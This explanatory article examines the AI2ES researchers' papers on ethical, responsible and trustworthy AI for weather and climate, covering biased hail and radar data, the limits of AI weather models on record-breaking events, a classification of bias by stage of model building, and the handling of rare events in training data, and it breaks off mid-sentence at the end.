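# The AI2ES papers on ethical, responsible and trustworthy AI in the environmental sciences

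## Why four researchers made an ethical case about weather and climate AI (2020–2022)

AI2ES is a US research institute, led by the University of Oklahoma, that works on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and the coastal ocean. Its members build AI that predicts hazards such as hail, tornadoes, winter storms and coastal fog, and they study what makes forecasters and emergency managers willing to rely on it. In 2022 four of them, McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and two colleagues, published *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, in which they warned environmental scientists that AI built on their data can do the sort of harm it had already done in criminal justice and finance. In later papers, members of the institute developed this warning into a classification of bias and a research agenda on trust.

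### The institute and the authors

Amy McGovern, a professor of computer science and meteorology at the University of Oklahoma, applied for the money in January 2020 and heard back in May, according to the university's *Trustworthy Research and Technology Key to Artificial Intelligence Institute's Success* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, announced the award on 26 August. It was setting up five AI institutes at once and gave each $20 million over five years. The University of Washington's *Faculty from Allen School, Evans School tapped for NSF institutes* (2020) lists McGovern's academic partners as Washington itself, Colorado State, North Carolina State, the University at Albany, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi and Del Mar College, a community college in Texas. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), Google, IBM,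 NVIDIA and a smaller company, Disaster Tech, also joined.

The institute has "trustworthy" in its name because of a practical problem. McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) wrote in *NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography* that AI had improved many forecasts, but that people who make life-or-death decisions often distrust a "black box", an algorithm whose workings they cannot see. The institute therefore brought computer scientists and meteorologists together with risk communication researchers, who interview forecasters and emergency managers about what would make them use such a tool. The founders also took on a task less related to forecasting, which was to tell their community about the damage AI had caused in other fields and help it avoid the same. The ethics paper was their main early attempt at this.

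McGovern had studied severe weather since the late 1990s. The University of Oklahoma's *Can OU Research Team Clear Up Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) lists her co-authors' posts. Imme Ebert-Uphoff is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Colorado State and leads machine learning at an atmospheric research institute there. David John Gagne is a machine learning scientist at NCAR and has a doctorate in meteorology from Oklahoma. Ann Bostrom is a professor of environmental policy at the University of Washington and works on risk communication research for AI2ES. Three of the four build models of the kind they were criticizing, and none holds a post in philosophy. Their ethical case therefore includes many examples from practice and fairly little ethical theory.

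### How a model learns and how it forecasts

The AI at issue is machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples without a programmer spelling out the rules. To predict hail, for example, a developer gathers training data from thousands of past storms. Each storm has a description, such as a radar image plus temperature and humidity, and a label recording whether hail fell. The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, which are arbitrary at first. A training program compares the formula's answers with the labels, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Given a description of a new storm, the trained model returns a probability of hail.

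This procedure doesn't check the labels against the actual weather. If hail reports come only from places where people live, the formula that best reproduces the labels will predict hail where people live. The authors call this coded bias, where "bias" means a systematic departure from the truth that the model picks up from its data. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, but this can miss the bias. Examples from the same archive have the same gaps, so a model can score well by repeating the archive's mistakes.

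Forecasting the whole atmosphere is a bigger job, and the standard method relies on the laws of physics rather than learning from examples. A physics-based forecast, also known as numerical weather prediction, begins with an estimate of the current atmosphere. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), that estimate combines an earlier short forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations. A computer then uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Since February 2025, ECMWF has also run an AI weather model alongside its physics-based one. Both start from the same estimate, but the AI model predicts the coming days from patterns in past weather instead of the equations, and it uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, according to ECMWF (2025).

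Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis, or gap-free reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF made by blending observations with a 2016 version of its physics-based model. An experiment by Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, suggests how closely such models depend on the data behind them. ECMWF was about to upgrade its physics-based model, which would also change the starting estimate that the AI models use. The three researchers compared forecasts up to ten days ahead from before and after the change, using root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error, where lower is better). The physics-based forecasts improved. None of the AI models did, and the three that had gone through extra training on ECMWF's recent estimates got worse.

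A still newer approach, which ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes, drops the starting estimate and forecasts directly from observations.

Very little of this was in use when the four authors wrote. Their examples are mostly narrower tools that estimate the chance of a tornado in the next hour or the amount of ice in a cloud. As late as January 2024, McGovern said in *How AI is Shaping Weather Research and Forecasting* (Frueh, 2024) that purely AI forecasts were "not ready for primetime yet".

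### A position paper

The four researchers posted a preprint in December 2021, and the journal *Environmental Data Science* received the manuscript on 14 December. The journal accepted a revised version on 23 February 2022, and Cambridge University Press published the paper online on 13 April.

The journal labeled it a position paper. According to Environmental Data Science's *Position Papers*, this category is for personal views on the use of AI and data science for environmental problems, or for discussions of ethical, legal and policy issues. The editors usually invite these articles, which run to about 5,000 words and go through a more streamlined review. The four researchers contributed an argument but no new data or code, so the paper's weight depends on their reasoning. Their facts come from earlier studies (including some of their own), news reports and an anecdote from a workshop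 tutorial.

### The argument

It has four steps:

1. People brought AI into other fields, often with the best intentions, and it did harm there.
2. Environmental scientists believe their own field is immune, because most of their data are observations and their methods are mathematical.
3. But people decide what to measure, how to label it and how to build the model.
4. So similar harms can arise in the environmental sciences.

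The researchers rely on two books, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, and on Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* for evidence of harm in other fields. They mention racial bias in criminal justice and growing inequality through finance but don't explain how either came about, so readers who doubt those accounts will have to consult the books.

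The four researchers call the belief in immunity a common misconception but cite no survey, so the claim that it is common rests on their word. McGovern also told Frueh that people thought weather data had no bias because sensors are objective. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues wrote in *AI2ES*, a 2024 overview of the institute, that many developers did not see how the AI troubles in the news affected their own work. They are well placed to know, but they all belong to one group. If they overestimate how common the belief is, the paper was less urgent than they thought, but the rest of its argument is unaffected.

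The case depends mostly on the claim about human choices, which is also the best supported. People choose where to put sensors, even if the sensors measure objectively. The US radar network covers the lowest part of the sky best around major cities and misses many rural counties with large Black populations, though McGovern told Frueh that nobody did this on purpose. Using mathematics doesn't remove human choices either, because a developer still picks the variables, the data sources, how to prepare the data, the type of model and its settings. Different choices can lead to very different results.

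The comparison with criminal justice is close in how the data are collected. Arrest records show where police made arrests, which is not quite where crimes happened, and hail reports show where somebody was around to see the hail. The comparison is looser in how predictions are used. A judge can act directly on a risk score for a person, whereas a hail forecast is for a place and often goes through a forecaster who can weigh it against radar, satellite images and experience. A gap in the hail data harms people only if it affects the model's predictions, the forecaster doesn't correct the error, and the people affected end up worse off than they would have been with their earlier forecast.

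The four researchers document the beginning of that chain with published measurements. They present most of the later links as possibilities, such as that a skewed dataset "might" lead a model to predict too little hail in the countryside. But they also cite a real case, in which a commercial system's faulty earthquake predictions forced Seattle to redo nearly finished plans for emergency shelters.

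The conclusion is therefore that these faults can occur, and a handful of good examples is enough to establish that. The researchers didn't count how many environmental AI systems have the faults or compare the failures with systems that work well, and they describe their list of problems as not exhaustive. The possibility of such faults is reason enough to test a model before relying on it, but without knowing how common they are, a weather service can't work out how much of its budget to spend on those tests.

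### Results, duties and virtues

How much the missing frequencies matter depends on one's ethical theory. Some theories judge an action by its results, others by whether it fulfills a duty or expresses a virtue. The researchers draw this distinction in a single sentence and add that reducing bias could satisfy both kinds of theory. They return to it when they discuss the people a model affects. Involving those people tends to improve the model, which is an argument from results, but the researchers write that it is also a moral obligation and virtuous.

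The authors treat honesty as a core duty of science, and they take it to require openness about where data came from and how sensitive a model is to its training. Leaving this out, they argue, disrespects the people the model is meant to help. On that view, a developer who knows about gaps in the data and keeps quiet has done wrong even if every forecast turns out fine. If only results counted, a flawed dataset would be a moral problem only once it made somebody's forecast worse, and how often that happened would matter a great deal. The argument from duty doesn't depend on such statistics, and the authors could have made more of it.

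In practice, the researchers combine duty and results. "We have a responsibility to ensure that we don't cause more harm than good," Gagne told Snider (2022) in *A call for ethical use of AI in Earth system science*. He describes a duty, but one defined entirely by results.

### Environmental justice

The four researchers took their standard of justice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which defined environmental justice as "the fair treatment and meaningful involvement of all people", whatever their race, color, national origin or income, in making, carrying out and enforcing environmental laws and policies. An archived copy of the EPA's *Learn About Environmental Justice* defines both terms. Fair treatment means that no group bears a disproportionate share of the environmental damage from industry, government and commerce. For involvement to be meaningful, people must be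 able to take part in decisions that may affect their health or surroundings and to influence the outcome, and officials must seek out those people and consider their concerns.

A hail forecast is neither a law nor a source of pollution, so the researchers were stretching the EPA's definition of environmental justice, though they don't say so. The definition still fits fairly well, since fair treatment can cover whether some communities get worse warnings than others, and involvement can cover whether anyone asked them before building the tool. A later version of the EPA's *Environmental Justice* page would have suited the researchers better because it also covered federal activities that affect health and the environment, which plausibly include a national weather service. It also added Tribal affiliation and disability to the list. On 12 March 2025, the EPA announced that it would shut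 down its environmental justice arm. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the idea sounded good in theory but had mainly served as an excuse to fund activists.

The four researchers also think AI can reduce injustice. Scientists already used it to detect deforestation, count endangered animals such as elephants in satellite images, and track bird populations by radar, and the four see such monitoring as a way to hold people to account for environmental damage. But monitoring reduces injustice only if somebody acts on the findings, and counting elephants is only distantly connected to the fair treatment of people. Their suggestion that AI could use satellite images to fill gaps in radar coverage fits the EPA's definition better, because it would help the places the radar network serves badly.

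### Three adjectives

The paper has "ethical, responsible, and trustworthy" AI in its title but doesn't define the three terms separately. "Ethical" and "responsible" nearly always appear as a pair, and nothing in the text depends on the difference between them. "Trustworthy" is used separately, but its relation to the other two varies. In the ethics paper, making sure that a model is trustworthy is a key part of ethical and responsible AI. In the introduction to the institute from the same year, McGovern and colleagues reverse this, describing ethical and responsible use as integral to creating trustworthy AI. The four researchers seem to have known that the ethics paper left this unfinished, since they describe it as the beginning of their work on how the concepts interact and promise a further paper with guiding principles.

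When the institute opened, Ebert-Uphoff spoke of methods "that are dependable and whose reasoning can be explained to the stakeholders", in Colorado State University's *CSU partners with the University of Oklahoma to develop new artificial intelligence institute* (2020). Dependability is a property of the system, and the ethics paper mostly treats trustworthiness as one too. Its example of an untrustworthy model is one that a company put into service before experts had tested it thoroughly.

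The institute formally defines trustworthiness as a judgment made by the user. In their 2024 overview in *AI Magazine*, McGovern and colleagues call it an "evaluation, or perception" of whether, when, why or how far someone or something should be trusted. They attribute this evaluation to the "trustee", the party that receives trust, which looks like a slip because the 2022 introduction has "trustor", the party that gives it. They add that the judgment is subjective and specific to a situation, and that time pressure and high stakes can affect it even when developers have followed every standard for trustworthy AI.

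The same model can be trustworthy in one sense and untrustworthy in the other. A forecaster in a hurry may distrust a thoroughly tested model, which is then trustworthy in the ethics paper's sense but, for that forecaster, untrustworthy by the institute's definition. More worryingly, a poor model with convincing output could meet the institute's definition simply because users believe it. The institute's researchers had warned that AI can generate weather images that look more accurate than they are. Their 2022 introduction says the aim is to increase trust "when warranted", but the definition doesn't include that condition.

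## The thirteen ways environmental AI can go wrong, according to the 2022 paper

Most of the 2022 paper is a list of problems, nearly all with an example. The 2021 preprint, *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* by McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, numbers them in three groups: three problems with training data, six with the model, and four with the workforce and society.

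Some of the paper's examples show a flaw in a dataset but not that any model learned it. Others are findings about models that researchers were studying or demonstrating. Only the Seattle earthquake maps clearly come from an AI system that failed after a customer had started to rely on it.

| Problem | Main example | What the example is |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Weather radar covers some Black communities poorly | Flaw in data |
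| Faulty labels | Hail reports follow roads and towns | Flaw in data |
| Tampering and lost data | False wind reports trace Alabama's border | Flaw in data |
| The developer's choices | A coarse heat map hides hot neighborhoods | Hypothetical case |
| Faulty strategies | A tornado model gives high probabilities for noise | Research finding |
| Plausible fakes | Forecasters judge AI-generated radar images | Research finding |
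| Use in the wrong situation | A model of snow in clouds gets unusual inputs | Research finding |
| Deployment too early | Three conflicting earthquake damage maps for Seattle | Deployed AI that failed |
| Lack of robustness | A temperature forecast hotter than the Sun's surface | Demonstration |
| Global products that undercut local ones | Weather apps with uniform forecasts | Argument |
| No local say in data and models | Seattle again | Deployed AI that failed |
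| Scientists shut out | Lack of AI training or computing power | Argument |
| Carbon emissions | Energy use of AI in general | Argument |

In this list, misuse mostly means applying a model where it doesn't work or feeding it false data. None of the thirteen problems involves people using an accurate forecast to harm others.

### Training data

Data are unrepresentative if they differ systematically from the conditions in which people will use the model. The paper's main example is the gaps in US radar coverage, which Jack Sillin of Cornell mapped against the Black population of the Southeast. Air quality sensors are a similar case. The EPA has just over 1,100, spread fairly evenly over the country. People have also installed more than 5,500 cheap PurpleAir sensors, but these are in areas significantly whiter and richer than the national average, so a model trained mainly on their data would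 best represent air quality in well-off neighborhoods.

Data can also be unrepresentative in time. Many sensors need sunlight, so they miss much of what happens at night. Because the climate is changing, a model trained on data from 1900 to 1970 may do badly on the weather of 2000 to 2020. A developer can discover this by testing the model on the later years. Faulty labels are harder to catch because the test data usually have the same fault.

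People report more hail and more tornadoes along roads and in towns. They also tend to overestimate wind speed and to report it in multiples of five knots, so a model that learns from their reports will classify some ordinary winds as severe. Instruments don't fully solve the problem. Radar doesn't measure hail on the ground, so somebody has to infer it from the signal, and the usual methods overestimate how much there is.

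Suppose a city county and a rural county have the same weather, each with 100 stormy days a year and hail on 10 of them. People report 9 of the hail days in the city county but only 3 in the rural one. If the developer of a hail model labels every day without a report "no hail", seven rural hail days enter the training data as days without hail.

If the model's inputs distinguish the counties, through location or a related variable such as elevation, it makes the smallest error against the reports by predicting a 9% chance of hail on a stormy day in the city and 3% in the countryside. The true chance is 10% in both. If the inputs don't distinguish them, the model learns from 12 reported hail days out of 200 and predicts 6% for both counties, which is also too low.

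The developer now tests the first model on the next year's reports, which again include 9 hail days in the city and 3 in the rural county, exactly matching the predicted rates. A model that predicted the true rates would score worse on this test. For the rural county, the average squared error against the reports is about 0.029 for a forecast of 3% and 0.034 for the correct forecast of 10%. Measured against the hail that actually fell, the correct forecast has the lower error, 0.090 compared with 0.095. But the developer can't calculate those last two numbers without a record of hail that doesn't depend on witnesses.

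This is a simple case of coded bias, which McGovern and colleagues write might make a model predict too much hail in cities as well as too little in the countryside. Missing reports alone explain only the rural error, because they make the city forecast in the example slightly too low as well. The model could predict too much urban hail if its developer tried to correct the shortfall by scaling up all the predictions to match the true total of 20 hail days. The city forecast would then rise to 15%, while the rural one would reach only 5%. If a weather service used the model in another region, its forecasts there would be biased too.

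A model trained on correct labels can still make worse forecasts for some places, because training reduces the average error and rare conditions contribute little to that average. In 2017, Gagne and colleagues found that a model predicting sunlight across Oklahoma had larger errors in the Panhandle, the dry strip in the west, than in the center of the state, because the dataset contained little Panhandle weather. This is stronger evidence than the maps of radar and hail reports, because the researchers measured the effect in a model's predictions.

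The remaining problem with training data is that people falsify them and storms destroy them. On mPING, an app through which the public reports local weather, somebody entered a long line of false wind reports that traced the border of Alabama, and many false and hateful reports led to the app's suspension in July 2020. A few plausible false reports would be much harder to spot than the outline of a state, and insurance fraud gives people a reason to make them up. The four researchers cite an estimate that about 10% of weather-related insurance claims are fraudulent and warn that these can end up in databases of severe weather, although they don't trace any that did.

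Storms cause gaps in the data when they cut power to instruments or destroy them. In May 2011, a weather station at El Reno, Oklahoma, recorded a gust of 151 miles per hour before the storm destroyed it. That station transmitted its data in time, but others may not, and the missing measurements will tend to come from the worst storms, which forecasters most need a model to recognize.

Developers often don't know about such flaws. When the paper came out, environmental scientists had no standard way to document a dataset's shortcomings and no established set of tests for common biases. A general certificate of quality wouldn't help much, because the same data can be fine for one purpose and biased for another.

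### Choices, shortcuts and fakes

Even with good data, a developer's choices can hide a problem. The four researchers imagine a model of urban heat that predicts one temperature for a large area. It averages a very hot neighborhood with cooler ones nearby, so the hot spot disappears from the map. A finer map could show it but might also add noise. The missing hot spot matters for environmental justice if a city uses the map to decide who needs help in a heat wave. The researchers don't name a city where this happened.

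A model can also learn a faulty strategy, relying on a pattern that happens to hold in the training data but not in the real world. Researchers can look for such strategies by building a model simple enough for an expert to follow, or by using explainable AI, a set of methods for working out what a more complicated model responds to. In one such check, researchers tested a tornado model developed by Lagerquist, McGovern and others by adding random noise to the radar image of a storm. They expected the predicted probability of a tornado to fall, but it stayed high even when the image was mostly noise. This suggests that the model relied less on the shape of the storm than a forecaster would. A forecaster would rarely see an image that noisy, so the result is more a reason to distrust how the model reaches its predictions than a measure of how often they are wrong.

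The four researchers worry that generative adversarial networks could produce plausible fakes. In these networks, one model generates images while another classifies images as real or generated, and training improves both until the generated images look realistic. Such an image might show a storm in fine but incorrect detail. But the main study the researchers cite doesn't support the fear that forecasters will be fooled. Ravuri and colleagues (2021) asked expert meteorologists to assess AI-generated radar forecasts of rain over the next few hours, and found that the meteorologists relied on their expertise instead of being swayed by realistic images.

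McGovern and colleagues say it is too early to judge other uses, which is fair, since Ravuri and colleagues tested only one application on experts. McGovern and colleagues are more convincing about models that fill holes in radar coverage. Such a model could produce a false weather feature in a place with few other instruments, and forecasters might have nothing to check it against for hours.

### Weather outside the training conditions

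A model can also fail because people use it in conditions that its training data didn't cover. This is dangerous because the model may give no warning. The paper gives two examples. A model that estimates the mass of snow in a cloud from radar measurements can return physically unrealistic amounts when the inputs are unusual. Models that replace parts of a physics-based forecast often do poorly in the opposite hemisphere, where many of the variables have the opposite sign.

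The 2022 paper lists robustness separately, but it is closely related. A robust model fails gracefully on unusual inputs, and its predictions obey the laws of physics. While preparing a workshop tutorial, one of its four authors gave a simple temperature model an input two standard deviations outside its training data, and the model predicted a temperature hotter than the surface of the Sun. Nobody would act on that forecast, but an error of five degrees would be easier to miss.

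Record-breaking weather is the most important test of this kind, because by definition the local training data contain nothing like it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, Sun et al. trained the AI weather model FourCastNet with all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest, removed from its training data, and it couldn't accurately forecast a Category 5 storm. When they removed these cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

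The idea for that experiment came from a real flood, which some of the same researchers studied at the University of Chicago. In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours across a square 100 km wide. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

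GraphCast could have managed this by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by using what it learned from similar but stronger storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they gave GraphCast extra training on data altered so that no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the local data unchanged. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm.

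The experiment shows that data from elsewhere affected the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the model learned from the altered data that storms of this type stop at 30 mm. A cleaner test would be to remove the strong storms and retrain the model from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive.

In October 2026, the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicized the work under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, which is broader than the findings. The Dubai storm was unprecedented only for Dubai, and GraphCast did badly on some of the heaviest rain anywhere. Sun and colleagues picked five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each produced at least 90 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included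 similar storms with up to 126 mm. The researchers also measured success against ERA5, the reanalysis used to train GraphCast, which can miss the highest rainfall totals. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the Dubai storm fairly well too, so the case doesn't show that AI was better.

A broader comparison at first favored physics-based forecasting. Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record from the training period, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model on these records at nearly all lead times. The AI models mostly did better on weather in general.

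Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compares two different types of forecast. Developers train such AI models to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, the best single forecast by that measure is 40°C, so the model won't predict 42°C even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A physics-based forecast calculates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict the extreme.

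Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. For heat over land in 2022, two AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at every lead time tested, up to five days. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than anything in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9% to 16%, but the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes.

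Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested forecasts from four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Their advantage grew as temperatures exceeded the old heat record by more, but shrank for wind as the records became more extreme.

Messori and colleagues still concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models are generally better for record-breaking events. But their formal review left out preprints, and almost all of its tests on records used AI models that give a single forecast. The newer comparisons for heat and cold are fairer, and AI does better in them. Neither covers rainfall, where the poor forecasts of the heaviest storms are still a good reason for caution. Ensembles also partly address the worry about errors without warning, since forecasters can read a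 wide spread as a sign that the forecast is uncertain.

### Seattle's earthquake maps

Seattle redid its shelter plans because of a commercial system that predicted earthquake damage. Three versions of the system produced very different maps for the same hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake. The company had used different data sources each time and made programming errors, such as counting every apartment in a high-rise as a separate building. The city considered ending the contract and kept the system only because the company found an outside funder and could offer it for free.

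McGovern and colleagues took the story from a 2019 *New York Times* article. They blame the company for leaving out experts and local users, releasing the system before anyone had tested it rigorously, and promising more accuracy than it had evidence for. They recommend that developers routinely estimate the uncertainty in a model's answers, which would have helped in this case if the estimates had been accurate.

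The Seattle case is the paper's best evidence that real users can be let down, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument. Counting apartments as buildings is an ordinary software bug that could have spoiled a system without any AI. The case also involves earthquakes rather than weather, and the city found the problem before an earthquake struck, so the documented harm was wasted planning and lost trust.

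### Workforce and society

For the four social problems, the researchers rely mostly on reasoning. Large companies and agencies want AI products that work everywhere, and these can help countries that couldn't build their own. But a free global forecast can also take users and revenue from a local provider that knows the area better. Weather apps, which had already become the main source of forecasts for younger people, present the weather the same way everywhere, so users may miss a rare local hazard that a television meteorologist would have pointed out. The global provider may also lack the local observations needed to check its forecasts. The researchers mention Google's work with local and government partners on flood forecasts in India and Bangladesh as a better model. They don't identify a local service that lost users or revenue to a global one, so their claim about competition is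 a prediction.

People affected by a model also often have no say in what data its developers collect. This limits what the model can do, because developers can't train it on data that nobody recorded. The researchers want developers to involve local people from the start and to work directly with Indigenous leaders if they use Indigenous knowledge. In Seattle, for example, local users could have caught some of the errors earlier. The paper gives no comparable example of a model harming an Indigenous community.

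Scientists can lose influence too. Leading environmental scientists who don't know AI must learn it or find a collaborator, and may feel less independent as a result. Others know the methods but don't have access to enough computing power. Most environmental AI needed only modest computing power in 2022, but some projects already required large facilities that few research groups could use. The paper calls for more teaching materials and shared computing.

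The list ends with carbon emissions. Training AI uses a lot of energy, and the researchers recommend smaller, simpler models, which would also be easier to understand. They cite AI's footprint in general but give no figure for environmental science, where the balance between energy used and saved may be different. ECMWF's AI weather model, for instance, uses far less energy per forecast than its physics-based model. Whether that saves energy overall depends on how much training the AI model needs and whether it replaces the older forecast, which it hasn't so far.

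## From a list of problems to a classification of bias and a research agenda on trust (2023–2024)

The 2022 list ranges from faulty hail labels to carbon emissions, and it gives developers little idea of what to check at which point. Two years later, its four authors and four AI2ES colleagues published *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences* (McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues, 2024), which covers only bias and sorts it by the stages of building a model. They adapted the classification from one that Schwartz and colleagues had drawn up in 2022 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They use "bias" more loosely than in the earlier AI2ES paper, since some entries are systematic errors in data and others are causes of error, such as developers having too much to read.

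### Fourteen kinds of bias

The classification divides bias into four categories, each with three or four subcategories. Systemic and structural bias comes from the society or organization behind the data. Human bias comes from how people process information, and data bias comes from how they choose and prepare the training data. Statistical and computational bias comes from the model and its tests.

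| Category | Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic and structural | Historical | Counts of tropical cyclones from before satellites are less certain |
| | Social | Forecasters assume the public can't use probabilities |
| | Institutional | Agencies deleted old forecasts to save storage |
| Human | Information overload | A developer with too many data sources decides in a hurry |
| | Attention | A developer checks which years a dataset covers but not which places |
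| | Working memory | A busy forecaster falls back on familiar tools |
| | Sense-making | People see patterns in very few data |
| Data | Selection | A developer trains a global model on Atlantic storms only |
| | Interpretation | A developer has to choose how to combine five-minute rain readings into hourly ones |
| | Processing | Flipping a weather map to get an extra training example reverses the winds |
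| | Physics | The Earth's curvature hides low-level weather from distant radar |
| Statistical and computational | AI model | A developer rejects deep learning out of habit, though it would work better |
| | Validation | A developer reports accuracy for an event that almost never happens |
| | Use and interpretation | A developer picks a test case because it was in the news |

One surprising example comes from the National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters declare when a new tropical cyclone has formed. Between 2000 and 2022, they did this more often in daylight, although storms can form at any hour and the researchers know of no rule about waiting for morning. The researchers suggest this may be because forecasters like to confirm the circulation near the surface on visible satellite images, which aren't available at night. A model trained with the declaration times as labels could learn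 when forecasters make their decisions instead of when storms form. People at the center may also find the pattern hard to notice because it is a normal part of their work.

As an example of social bias, McGovern and colleagues cite Anbarci and colleagues, who found in 2011 that forecasts were more accurate in places with higher average household incomes. The finding predates current AI weather models, so AI didn't cause this inequality, though it might carry it forward. The example also fits awkwardly with their definition of social bias as reliance on stereotypes or shared cultural assumptions, since richer places could get better forecasts simply because they have more instruments.

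Their example about probabilities fits better. Studies show that many people use probabilities sensibly, for instance by changing their plans for the day, but many forecasting organizations don't publish them, partly because they think the public isn't sophisticated enough. A developer who shares that assumption may build a model that gives a single answer when probabilities would serve people better.

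The researchers discuss ERA5 under historical bias. They have used it for much of their work and think highly of it, but they have noticed that AI developers who don't work with weather scientists often treat it as the truth about past weather, although its documentation lists known faults. Developers who train a model on ERA5 and also test it against ERA5 will miss any error the model learned from that data.

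The researchers added physics bias themselves, and they call it unique to the Earth sciences. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the ground curves away beneath it. By simple geometry, a beam that starts out level is about 0.8 km above the ground after 100 km and 3.1 km after 200 km, so it misses weather closer to the ground. Similarly, a satellite in low orbit measures a hurricane only when it passes overhead, at irregular intervals, and misses what happens in between.

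The label "physics bias" can be misleading, though. Physics limits a radar's range near the ground, but coverage also depends on where people put the radars. The poorly covered counties in the Southeast are therefore as much an example of systemic bias as of physics bias.

### How one bias leads to another

McGovern and colleagues expect biases to cascade from one category to the next and multiply. Several of their examples fit together into such a chain. Governments and donors have invested little in weather radar in the global South, which is a historical and social bias. A developer who wants a worldwide storm model but lacks time to study all the available datasets picks the familiar US radar archive. To fill the gaps elsewhere, the developer trains a second model to produce synthetic radar images from satellite data, but can train it only where real radar exists. The developer then tests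 the result in the same well-covered places, where it appears to work well.

Each step in this chain is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure a cascade in a real project, so "multiplying" is a hypothesis. Their evidence on human bias also comes mostly from general psychology rather than from studies of people building weather models.

The boundaries between categories aren't firm either. *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) mentions the choice of a test score under data bias, whereas the full classification, published two months later, puts it under statistical and computational bias. Two people could therefore sort the same fault differently, which would matter to anyone counting how often each kind of bias occurs, though it matters little to a developer who only wants a reminder to check the test score.

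In discussing AI model bias, the researchers wrote that purely data-driven models might struggle with conditions outside their training data, while physics-based models would still give realistic answers in unprecedented heat waves. But in the later comparisons of ensembles, AI did better on record heat than the physics-based models.

### Rare storms and rebalanced data

The paper's only experiment with models concerns processing bias. A tropical cyclone intensifies rapidly if its maximum wind speed rises by an unusually large amount in 24 hours, and researchers often set the threshold so that only the largest 5% of changes qualify. A model could then be right 95% of the time by never predicting rapid intensification. To prevent this, developers give the rare cases more weight during training.

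McGovern and colleagues compared three ways of doing so, using tropical cyclones from 2005 to 2021. All their models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Class weighting penalizes mistakes on rare cases more heavily, and random oversampling repeats the rare cases. The third method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), creates artificial cases, each at a random point between a rare case and one of the rare cases most similar to it. If one storm was over water at 28°C and the other at 30°C, the artificial storm might be over water at 29.2°C, with every other measurement also 60% of the way from the first storm to the second.

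The researchers repeated the exercise on 25 randomly resampled versions of the data. The three methods scored similarly on the critical success index, which is the number of correct alarms divided by the total of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. But the SMOTE forests raised fewer false alarms and detected fewer rapid intensifications.

A single score can hide this difference. In an invented example with 100 rapid intensifications, one model catches 60 and raises 80 false alarms, while another catches 45 and raises 35. The first scores 60/180 and the second 45/135, both one third.

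Which model is better depends on whether a missed intensification does more damage than a false alarm, and "bias" is an odd word for that choice. The result may also depend on the cutoff, which is the probability the developer requires before a random forest's output counts as an alarm. A lower cutoff for the SMOTE forests would have raised both their detections and their false alarms, so the sampling method may not fully explain the result.

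The researchers also warn about the more drastic step of rebalancing the data. If an event such as a tornado makes up 1% of the cases and a developer raises its share to 50%, the model can learn to recognize the event but may predict it far too often. The researchers don't say how large this error is.

Suppose 1,000 storms look alike in the data and 100 of them produce a tornado, so the true chance is 10%. To get equal numbers of tornado and non-tornado cases across the whole dataset, the developer keeps every tornado case and one in 99 of the others. About 9 of the 900 storms without a tornado remain. In the training data, 100 of these 109 storms produce a tornado, so the model learns a probability of about 92%.

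The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Moving a 1% event to 50% of the training data multiplies the odds by 99:

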